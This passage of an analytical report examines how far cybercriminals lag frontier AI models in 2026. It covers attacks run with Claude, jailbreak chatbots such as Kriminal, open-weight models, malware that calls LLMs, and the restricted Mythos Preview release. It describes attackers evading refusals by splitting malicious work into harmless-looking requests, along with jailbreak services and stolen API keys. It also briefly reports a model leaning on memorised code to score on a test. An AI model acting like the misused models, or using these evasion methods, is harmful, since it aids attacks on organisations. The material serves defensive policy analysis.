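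| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking | espionage | about 50 organisations | student data, citizens' addresses and access to a retailer's systems |
| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | money | software companies, an airline, an energy company and others | over a terabyte from one victim; data on about 200 customers of another |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking | money | booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | 26 gigabytes from one victim; AI keys from another |
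| GTG-50029, one French-speaking activist | politics | 42 organisations | internal access to at least 14 |

The Russian group used AI agents to keep its malware hidden. The agents checked whether security products had begun to detect a program and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. The group also took over systems that ran guest Wi-Fi in hotels, to reach people connected with Ukraine. Microsoft had described this method in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch. Its description supports Anthropic's account of the attacks but doesn't confirm Claude's part in them.

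ShinyHunters is a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of its suspected affiliates broke into a software company, then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours. Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all the work. In another attack, the criminals went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

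Many of these attackers used Claude at other people's expense. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks. The stolen keys gave them the same models as paying customers, whereas resellers often charge a markup or supply older models. When GTG-50020 stole keys from an AI company, it automatically switched its own attacks to them.

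GTG-50020 also tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release version of Claude, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. None of its attempts worked. The group could get public models within hours of breaking into a customer's systems, but it couldn't get anything more advanced than those.

The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic doesn't give version numbers, so exactly how far these models lagged the frontier is unknown. Anthropic found no hacking with Fable 5, a stronger model that went on public sale in June, and credits that model's safeguards. But Fable 5 had been available for less than three months when the period ended, and some attackers may have escaped detection. If Anthropic is right, its safeguards kept some attackers a model behind the public frontier that summer.

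The safeguards on the other models worked inconsistently. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian attacker using free accounts. It refused less consistently when the attacker split the work into harmless-looking pieces across later sessions.

Other companies seldom name the model in their 2026 reports. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described prominent criminals who had planned a mass attack using a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. The flaw let someone with a valid password skip the second login check on a popular administration tool. Google helped the vendor deal with the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

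Google has high confidence that AI helped find this flaw and write the exploit, but doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini. The exploit had textbook formatting, long explanations and an invented severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google adds that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which language models are good at noticing and older scanning tools tend to miss. Nobody can calculate the lag without knowing which model the criminals used, and it could have been an open-weight model.

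eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* covers a later Google report on the second quarter of 2026. In one case, attackers used agents to steal login details on a large scale in under six hours.

OpenAI had taken a more modest view of such cases. In October 2025 it reported banning accounts that Russian-speaking criminals had apparently used to develop malware, including programs for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. Its *Cyber Operation* (2025) links the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users posted evidence of the work on a Telegram channel for criminals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concludes that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining "novel offensive capability" from its models. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*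 (2026) mostly cover scams and covert influence campaigns.

The two companies' views are closer than they sound. Anthropic also found that the attacks of 2026 relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched systems. Some attackers discovered new flaws, but these were of familiar kinds. The main change was that one person could attack dozens of organisations at once.

### State groups and criminals

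At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho warned against drawing conclusions about everyday crime from the espionage campaign. State-backed groups have money, specialists and long-term goals, while most criminals have limited resources and look for easy opportunities. The distinction is still useful, but the cases of 2026 show that criminals can also run largely automated attacks with a commercial model. The extortionist of June 2025 started before the Chinese group, although a person directed the extortion much more closely than the espionage campaign.

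Anthropic now argues that state groups differ from criminals more in intent than in sophistication, but its own cases suggest that this goes too far. The Russian group had spying tools for Windows, Android and iPhones, and broke into hotel suppliers to reach particular guests. The criminals mostly started with exposed passwords or keys and attacked whichever organisation these belonged to. One criminal also left a server's address and several access codes for Telegram bots exposed.

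The criminals in these reports were also experienced. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale years before AI agents existed, and GTG-50020 had already broken into booking platforms. Claude seems to have let experienced people do more, which fits what forum members reported about programming. The ransomware seller of 2025 is still the clearest case of AI replacing skill.

Some attackers don't clearly fit either category. Two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for an offensive hacking job at a security company. Some North Korean workers take remote programming jobs under false identities to earn money for the state. Anthropic found that some of them seemed unable to write code or a professional email without Claude, but still held jobs. Most of their requests were for ordinary web development, so the model had no obvious reason to refuse.

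### The accounts that providers catch

Anthropic chose the 2026 cases because they were notable or new, and says they aren't typical misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work for Anthropic, analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

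About two thirds of the accounts (560) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, as the Chinese group did. The typical banned user was therefore preparing tools rather than letting an agent run an attack, even though 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the user posed, Claude's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. A higher score does not mean that an attack succeeded. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers accept that better detection may explain part of the increase, but they also saw more requests for help with work inside networks that attackers had already entered.

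Even this sample can't show how common direct misuse is. It includes only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, and nobody knows how many attackers Anthropic missed. If 200 attackers use a model each year, and the provider catches 20% of them one year and 40% the next, the cases it reports will double from 40 to 80 although the number of attackers hasn't changed.

A provider may also see only part of an attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages. One company may see a request to translate a message while another sees the malware. These reports are good evidence that criminals use current commercial models for serious attacks, but we can't use them to estimate how many do.

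### Malware that calls a model

In the cases described so far, a person or an agent used the model from the attacker's side. Some malware instead contacts a model while running on the victim's device. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had started using such malware in real operations. The table combines Google's findings with those of Ciancaglini and Sancho.

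| Malware | Reported | Model it calls | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | July 2025 | an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face | finds and steals files |
| MalTerminal | September 2025 | an OpenAI model | creates ransomware or gives the attacker remote control |
| PROMPTFLUX | November 2025 | Gemini | rewrites its own code to avoid detection |
| QUIETVAULT | November 2025 | Gemini or Claude | looks for passwords and other secrets |
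| PROMPTSPY | by May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | operates an Android phone |

LameHug is the best example of real use. Ukraine's computer emergency team found it in attacks on state agencies and linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group associated with the Russian military. The program contained fixed prompts for generating commands to search the computer and send out its files. PROMPTFLUX looked unfinished, with some of its features still switched off.

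None of these programs needed a frontier model. MalTerminal used an API endpoint that OpenAI retired in November 2023. PROMPTSPY sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, which returns the place to tap or swipe. A better model would add little to such a narrow task.

Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt that such malware will spread, because providers can revoke its API keys and building in a model makes the download conspicuous. Two of the programs partly avoid the problem with keys. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new Gemini key while it is running, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Google still disabled the accounts and other resources behind it, and found no infected apps in its official store. Ciancaglini and Sancho had expected attackers to try replacing keys, and thought providers would respond by examining requests more closely.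 QUIETVAULT can use AI tools already installed on the victim's computer, according to the same Google group, so the attacker may not need a key.

Ciancaglini and Sancho describe another problem that neither method solves. A model doesn't write the same program every time. Suppose an attack needs three new pieces of code, and each works on 90% of infected computers. All three will work on only about 73% of them, and the attacker won't know in advance which computers those are. With ordinary malware, the author can test one program and send the same copy to every victim.

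## What sets the gap

An attacker with a working Claude account has almost no model lag, while the customers of a rebranded Mistral chatbot may be four years behind. Neither has to stay with one source. A criminal can use a commercial model for one job and an open-weight model for the next, so what matters is the best option available for the job:

lag for one user and one job = shortest delivered lag among the routes that user can take

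Making a route worse therefore lengthens a user's lag only if it was the user's best route, and improving a route shortens the lag only if it is then the best. As a result, some obstacles that look important matter only to certain users.

### The routes compared

In the table, "measured" means someone compared the models on the same tests, and "inferred" means the figure comes from release dates or separately published scores. All the delivered lags are inferred because nobody has benchmarked these services against frontier models.

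| Route | Underlying model | Model lag | Delivered lag | What lengthens the delivered lag | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own or stolen commercial account, 2025–26 | current Claude and other public models | about zero (inferred) | weeks for harmless-looking requests, unknown for openly malicious ones | refusals and bans | anyone for simple jobs, mostly experienced people for attacks |
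| Kriminal, 2026 | Grok 3 or Grok 4 | about zero when each came out (inferred) | at least 13 to 18 months | old model, message limits, failed jailbreaks | anyone who can pay $13 a month |
| Xanthorox, 2025 | Gemini, version uncertain | about zero when it came out (inferred) | up to about 23 months | possibly an old model, no web access, bans | anyone who can pay $300 a month |
| Large open-weight model on rented chips, 2026 | GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 | 4 to 7 months (measured) | 4 to 8 months | removing safeguards, setting up servers | skilled groups with some money |
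| Uncensored model on a home computer | small open-weight models | up to a year (measured in 2025, for general ability) | a year or more | compression, slow hardware | patient people with technical knowledge |
| WormGPT, 2023 | GPT-J | about 12 months (measured) | about 37 months | the seller's late start and choice of model | anyone who could pay about €100 a month |
| Leaked Russian-market service, 2026 | probably Mistral-7B | at least 10 months (inferred) | at least 4 years | an old model sold as something else | beginners who believe the advert |

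These cases suggest three ranges for 2026. People who can make their requests look harmless are at most about a month behind the public frontier. Those who need a model that never refuses, and can run a large one, are four to eight months behind. Customers of criminal chatbots are probably one to four years behind.

The middle range has the best support. AISI's tests and Epoch AI's scores give similar results, and so does a separate study that 4o4 AI reports from Jack Clark's newsletter. The study's researchers built 291 hacking tasks, and ten professionals helped estimate how long each would take a person. They put GLM-5, an open-weight model from February 2026, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. The range for chatbot customers has much weaker support, because it depends on a few services that researchers happened to be able to examine.

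### Open weights

Open weights limit how far a competent criminal's model can lag the frontier, however strict commercial providers become. Suppose the best open-weight model is five months behind the frontier, and refusals and bans make the newest commercial model no more useful for openly malicious work than an unrestricted model from nine months earlier. A group that can run the open-weight model would lag by five months, rather than the nine it would lag if nobody had published any weights.

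If new releases stopped, people would still have the models they had already downloaded. The lag would grow from its current length by a month every month, for as long as the frontier kept moving.

Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how the lag would change if only Chinese developers stopped releasing open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on a general index, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Without the Chinese models, the lag on that index would have been nearly twice as long, assuming American developers had still released the same models.

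There is strong evidence that criminals could use open-weight models to limit their lag behind the frontier, but only weak evidence that they have done so. Most of the hackers whose exposed chat logs Cisco Talos studied were using closed models. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But open-source agent software can send its requests to a closed model, so the attack may not have used an open-weight model.

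### Safeguards and account bans

If commercial providers dropped their safeguards, anyone with an ordinary subscription could immediately get malware from the best public model. The delivered lag would fall to about zero, and jailbreak sellers would lose almost all of their market.

Two illicit services from 2023 come close to a controlled test of how much jailbreaks matter. EscapeGPT and XXXGPT ran on the same model, but EscapeGPT, which apparently had the better jailbreak, was far better at producing malicious code. Prices from 2026 also suggest that avoiding refusals matters, since a forum seller asked many times more for an account with fewer refusals than thieves received for a stolen cookie.

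Hughes and colleagues also found encouraging signs that safeguards were preventing new forms of harm from growing. But the forums they studied represent ordinary criminals better than capable attackers. The groups that Anthropic caught in 2025 and 2026 got current models to do a lot of work by splitting attacks into innocent-looking pieces. Safeguards slowed these groups down, made them lose accounts, and eventually exposed them, but hardly increased their model lag.

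Safeguards on the newest models matter most. A provider that protects its latest model well but its previous one badly leaves criminals one model behind, as may have happened with Fable 5. That lag may be only a few months.

### Training a rival model

Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5 and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, but it labels both estimates speculative. It is more confident in its estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

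These numbers give a rough price for the training run. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training. This estimate assumes that the run achieves 40% of that. Spheron, which rents out computing, lists eight H200s at $26.56 to $41.76 an hour, or $3.32 to $5.22 per chip.

cost = FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 per second × 3,600 seconds) × price per chip-hour

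| Model | Estimated FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost at rental prices | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 4 million | $13 million to $21 million | 5.5 months |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 46 million | $150 million to $240 million | 5 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 350 million | $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion | 40 years |

These figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude. They leave out staff, data and failed experiments, but they also use list prices, and a large developer would pay less per hour. WormGPT's known income of about $10,000 to $12,000 would have covered less than a thousandth of the cheapest run.

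The richest ransomware gangs have taken in enough money to train a model like Kimi K2.5, but doing so would have meant spending millions of dollars on something they could download for free. The model was already nearly six months behind GPT-5 on Epoch AI's general index when it came out in January 2026.

Cheap computing alone would not be enough for criminals to build frontier models. Ciancaglini and Sancho also list training data and specialised expertise among the obstacles. The cost of training explains why criminals don't build their own, but it doesn't lengthen their lag while others keep publishing good models. It would matter much more if those releases stopped.

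### Running someone else's model

Running a large model takes far less computing than training it, but the hardware still has to hold all the weights. According to vLLM's *GLM-5.2*, a guide from the makers of a free program for running models, a copy of the model that stores each parameter in eight bits fits on one server with eight H200s, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. A four-bit copy takes up about 465 gigabytes.

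Kimi K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Yotta Labs (2026), another computing company, reports that the download is 1.56 terabytes and that Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips to run it. A smaller installation is possible and would probably be enough for one group. K3 uses only 16 of its 896 specialised parts for each token, but Featherless, a model-hosting company, explains that this doesn't save memory because nobody can predict which parts the next token will need.

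The table uses Spheron's prices and assumes the chips run 730 hours a month. The Kimi K3 prices are spot prices from November 2026, which are lower because the owner can usually take the machines back at short notice.

| Model | Hardware | Price per hour | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, four-bit | at least 411 gigabytes by Spheron's estimate | from $9.52 | from $6,900 |
| GLM-5.2, eight-bit | 8 H200 chips | $26.56 to $41.76 | $19,400 to $30,500 |
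| Kimi K3 | 8 B300 chips | $53.92 | $39,400 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 H100 chips | $70.40 | $51,400 |

Compressing a model to four bits can cut the cost of running it by about two thirds, based on Spheron's prices. A successful criminal group could afford even K3, and anyone can rent the machines by the hour at those prices. A ransomware gang could run K3 for almost two months on one $75,000 payment, the bottom of the range in Anthropic's first extortion case.

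These costs are much harder for a chatbot seller to bear. At $34.99 a month, the price of Kriminal's second paid tier, a seller would need about 555 subscribers to cover the cheapest eight-bit server and 200 to cover the four-bit one. The leaked service had about 200 paying customers in total. This is probably an important reason sellers prefer small models and wrappers. Paying a hosting company for each answer from GLM-5.2 is far cheaper for a seller with few customers, but the company can close the account.

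People who run a model at home can either compress a large one to fit limited memory or use a smaller one. Codersera, citing the compression specialists Unsloth, reports that a two-bit copy of GLM-5.2 takes up about 239 gigabytes. It runs on a Mac with 256 gigabytes of memory, or on a computer with that much ordinary memory and a 24-gigabyte graphics card. These machines are expensive, but they cost less than renting a server for a few months.

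The home user gets a slower and probably less accurate model. GLM-5.2 uses 39 billion parameters for each token, which take up about 12.5 gigabytes in the two-bit copy. An ordinary desktop computer can read perhaps 90 gigabytes a second from its main memory, so it would produce about seven tokens a second. vLLM reports more than 70 tokens a second on a server with eight H20 chips. A long attack that takes a server one night could take the home computer three to five days. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 come from an eight-bit copy, so they may not apply to the two-bit copy.

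Smaller models are a better prospect. Yotta Labs' *GLM 5.3 Flash Hardware Requirements* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2. In Z.ai's own tests, the model matched the full GLM-5.3 on several agent benchmarks at a tenth of the price. At four bits per parameter, it would need about 160 gigabytes of memory, still too much for a gaming graphics card. The tests also provide little evidence of how well it can hack.

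For models that do fit on such a card, the best estimate is still Epoch AI's from August 2025, which put the lag at a year or less. If hardware were free, a technically able person working at home could cut their lag from about a year to between four and eight months. A group that already rents servers would save money, but its lag would stay the same.

### Skill and demand

Criminal chatbots would lose most of their customers if every beginner had an expert's skills. Beginners would then recognise a weak model, and would run a better one or split a job into requests that a commercial model accepts. Their lag behind the frontier would fall from years to months, and they would get more out of whatever model they used.

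A better model without the skill does much less, judging by the forum members who still needed an expert to fix the code. Hughes and colleagues borrow a six-stage account of how criminal uses of technology grow, which helps explain this. Suitable conditions have to exist, people have to get past the barriers to entry, and someone has to find a way to expand. Growth then depends on bottlenecks and on how much defenders get in the way, until competition for the same victims or resources limits it. A capable model lowers the barriers to entry but does little about a bottleneck such as getting stolen money out of a bank.

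Hughes and colleagues also describe the cybercrime underground as poor at frontier research but good at adapting what industry and governments invent. That fits reports that experienced criminals began using Claude Code soon after ordinary programmers did. The evidence that skill helps set the gap is fairly strong because it comes from several independent sources, including forum posts, job adverts and exposed chat logs. The main exception is the ransomware seller described by Anthropic, who apparently sold working encryption that they couldn't have written unaided.

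Skilled people may also leave a capability unused because they don't need it. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic attackers still succeed with flaws that are years old, so they have little reason to ask a model for new ones. Lack of demand also seems to explain most of WormGPT's delay. Better models alone won't shorten this part of the adoption lag. It will probably shrink when the old methods stop working or when AI makes the new ones just as easy.

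### Fraud

If sellers were honest about which models they use, few customers besides beginners would benefit. A customer who now gets a disguised Mistral-7B would know its age and might choose Kriminal instead, cutting the delivered lag from more than four years to 13 to 18 months. But new models would still be no cheaper to supply or easier to jailbreak, so even well-informed customers might remain a year behind.

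Fraud also discourages sellers from offering anything better, as in Akerlof's model of the used-car market. No one knows how much this lengthens the lag. There is better evidence that fraud harms beginners directly, though the most detailed case comes from a single leaked service.

### Two users on the same day

This example compares a hypothetical beginner with a hypothetical skilled group on 19 August 2026, the day ThreatDown published its findings on Kriminal. The beginner buys Kriminal's $34.99 plan. The group runs an eight-bit copy of GLM-5.2, one of the best open-weight models that summer, for 176 hours a month on eight H200s rented from Spheron. For simplicity, both pay list price.

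Availability and cost come from the sources above. The percentages in the table are invented, to show how the different causes combine:

share of jobs finished = share the model can do × share of requests answered × share of answers the user can put to use

| | Beginner | Skilled group |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Grok 4, at best | GLM-5.2 |
| Monthly cost | $35, or about $50 if three in ten sellers deliver nothing | $4,700 to $7,300 |
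| Age of that level of ability | 13 months | 6 months for short tasks, 9 for long attacks |
| Jobs the model can do | 50% | 60% |
| Requests answered | 70% | 95% |
| Answers put to use | 30% | 90% |
| Jobs finished | 10.5% | 51% |

The average lag for short tasks is about ten months, which matches neither user's actual lag. The average would also rise towards 13 months if more beginners bought subscriptions, even though the most dangerous users would be no further behind. A single figure also leaves out how the lag varies by task. Both users can get a decent phishing email without any meaningful delay, but the group's lag is three months longer for a complete attack than for finding one flaw.

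In the example, the two models differ by only ten percentage points, but the number of jobs finished differs by a factor of nearly five. Suppose the best public model can do 75% of the jobs and answers every request. The beginner would finish 22.5% with it, less than half of what the group finishes with GLM-5.2. The real percentages could be very different, but a short model lag doesn't make a beginner as dangerous as an expert.

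### Counting models that laboratories have not released

All these lags are longer if the frontier includes models that laboratories have finished but not released. Edwards and Emberson think that their four-month estimate of the general lag is probably too low for this reason. The correction is to add the time that the matching frontier model spent inside the laboratory:

lag behind the laboratories = lag behind public models + time before release

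The time between training a model and releasing it varies a lot. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Other models may have been released after only a few weeks. If the usual wait is one to seven months, the best open-weight models were roughly five to 14 months behind the laboratories' internal models in hacking, compared with four to seven months behind public models. The ends of that range are unlikely because they combine the shortest lag with the shortest wait, or the longest lag with the longest wait. A criminal who uses the newest commercial model on the day of its release would still be one to seven months behind the laboratories.

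This calculation measures how far criminals lag the laboratories. It exaggerates how far Chinese developers trail American ones, because Chinese developers also hold models back. Moonshot AI, for example, sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before publishing the weights.

Restricted models are easier to compare because some outsiders can use them. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the lag on this test was about five months, within the range of four to seven months for public models. This doesn't account for anything more capable that Anthropic had by August but hadn't announced.

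### What would shift the lag

Better open-weight models would shorten the lag for groups that need unrestricted answers and can run the models themselves. If the best open-weight model were two months behind the frontier instead of five, those groups would also be two months behind. Beginners would gain little until a seller could afford to host such a model, or until one could run on a cheap computer. Progress in small models could therefore matter more for ordinary crime than another large model like Kimi K3.

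Stronger commercial safeguards would push more criminals towards open-weight models, a shift ReliaQuest has already seen. A group that can run GLM-5.3 would switch to it once safeguards made commercial models less useful, and further safeguards would then have no effect on that group. People who can't run a large model would fall further behind, because their next-best option is a small model or a dubious subscription. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so keeping criminals away from those closed models is still useful.

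Beginners would gain the most from agents that need less skill to use. In the example above, an agent that let the beginner use 80% of the answers would raise the share of jobs they finish from 10.5% to 28%, even with the same older model and the same refusals. That is more than the beginner would gain from the best public model.

Agents can already do some of this. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human direction. Loading a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read a victim's files and steal their saved passwords. But experts designed the experiment, and a criminal would still have had to get victims to visit the page and make money from the stolen data. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can handle the whole job.

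## What the gap means for release policy

Claude Mythos Preview is the best test so far of whether holding a model back gives defenders useful time. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of the model to look for flaws in their own systems and open-source programs. It also warned that similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

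On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, for general use. Anyone with a subscription could use it, though probably not for openly malicious hacking, since its safeguards passed some requests on to a weaker model.

### How large the jump was

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two skills: finding software flaws and building exploits for them. To measure exploit building, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into an index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which went on general sale 16 days after the Mythos announcement, was about three months ahead.

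AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, but Epoch AI explains that several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, or tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

The improvement in finding flaws is less certain. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had also started spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere it seems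 to have raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, which saves reviewers a lot of work.

If Epoch AI is right, the restriction mainly withheld the ability to turn a flaw into a working exploit. A working exploit helps defenders confirm that a flaw is real, but attackers need that ability more. The restriction is therefore easier to justify than if the model had only been better at finding flaws.

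### The preparation window

AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in hacking. Counting from 7 April, that lag would give a preparation window ending between 7 August and 7 November 2026.

That may be too early, since AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat the much larger jump in April. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, ordinary progress would have reached its level in about November 2026. Open-weight models following four to seven months behind that trend would reach it between March and June 2027. The two forecasts are seven months apart, a long time for anyone planning repairs.

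GLM-5.3 nearly fulfilled the earlier forecast. Its weights came out at the end of August, less than five months after the Mythos announcement.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 165 | 160 |
| Working exploits in 410 attempts | 56 | 50 |
| Irregular's multi-stage attacks completed | 29% of runs | at most 23% of runs |

The last figure for GLM-5.3 is an upper bound. The model completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, and the figure assumes it succeeded on every attempt at those three. The comparison also assumes that Irregular used the same scenarios for both models.

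Headlines such as *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) fit the first two rows well. Z.ai's own results suggest a larger gap. According to Tabbit, GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as only modestly better than Mythos Preview. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Fable 5 completed 247.

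Memorised code may also have inflated some of GLM-5.3's results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code memorised from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. They had seen closed models do this too, so it doesn't necessarily distort comparisons between models. But a high score on familiar code may overstate how well a model would do on a company's private software.

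The next candidate, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November, three days before the end of AISI's range. Based on early benchmark results, Ament and colleagues thought it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at building exploits. Even if it was, it may not have matched Mythos Preview at running a whole attack.

For exploiting known flaws, the window therefore probably lasted five to seven months. The slower forecast now looks wrong for this skill. For complete attacks, there was no good evidence by early December that any open-weight model had matched April's restricted model. Some partners had a slightly longer window than these dates suggest, because they had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it.

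### What defenders did with the time

Mozilla used the time to fix many more security bugs in its Firefox browser. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both better models and better methods for directing them and filtering their output, so access to Mythos Preview explains only part of the increase.

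Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes from this that defenders now have a chance to win decisively. Browser makers had long aimed instead to make exploits so expensive that only the richest attackers could afford them. Mozilla's conclusion is plausible for a program with a fixed amount of code, a skilled security team and automatic updates, because the team can remove flaws faster than programmers add new ones, but most software has fewer of these advantages.

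The figures for Glasswing as a whole are much less encouraging. Fasano and colleagues write that defenders used the programme to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found with AI. Of the 5,083 flaws it counted, only 217 (about 4%) were marked as fixed. Anthropic had reported the other 4,866 to the software's maintainers (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

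The true share of flaws fixed is probably higher, since maintainers may fix a flaw before anyone updates the ledger, and partners such as Mozilla also repair flaws in their own products. But even if four out of five fixes were missing from the ledger, about four fifths of the flaws would still be open. Someone has to confirm each report, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything. Many open-source programs depend on a few volunteers, who can't do this work faster just because a model finds flaws faster.

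Publishing a fix also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the new code with the old and find the flaw. In June, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos had built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. Ament and colleagues similarly let GLM-5.3 use fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users when it attacked six versions of Firefox. Each attack cost about $1,000 and took no more than two days.

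The researchers had spent more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. A criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of this preparation, though only once. Similar attempts on Chrome failed after about $100,000 had been spent. The recent Firefox attacks also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. The experiment is strong evidence that an open-weight model can exploit this delay, but it doesn't show that every browser is as easy to attack.

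Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose a fix becomes public at a random point in the week and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit. The attacker finishes before the update ships in five cases out of seven, and then has an average of two and a half days to use the exploit. If the browser shipped updates every day, that attacker would always be too late. An attacker who needed only 12 hours, the fastest time in the experiment, would still finish before the update for half the fixes, but would then have an average of six hours to use the exploit. Ament and colleagues also recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them.

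Users are safe only once they have installed the update. Axios points out that most attacks use known flaws that the victims haven't patched, and that companies often have to test updates and schedule downtime before installing them. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI says in The Next Web that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. A five-month window was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of flaws, but many of the organisations that criminals often extort probably needed longer to patch their systems.

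### Giving defenders access first

*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as differential access, in which the developer gives a model to selected users before others. The best argument for it is that a few companies maintain software that billions of people use. Once Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw for everyone, attackers can't exploit it, whichever model they have. A developer can also start differential access without waiting for a law.

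A developer can't control what its rivals release, however. GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits, but anyone could buy it within weeks of the announcement. Restricting Mythos Preview therefore withheld only the ability it had beyond GPT-5.5's. The restriction would have achieved more if OpenAI had adopted the same policy at the same time.

The choice of defenders also caused resentment. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to this selective access and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Z.ai had a commercial interest, but the complaint is reasonable because small teams have the least money for security staff and many large companies depend on their code.

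In October Anthropic widened access to its most capable models, offering security professionals three tiers with fewer blocked requests. Glasswing members moved to one of these tiers. The change should help defenders whom the April list left out, but it also gives criminals more accounts to steal. Forum users were trying to buy vetted accounts earlier in the year.

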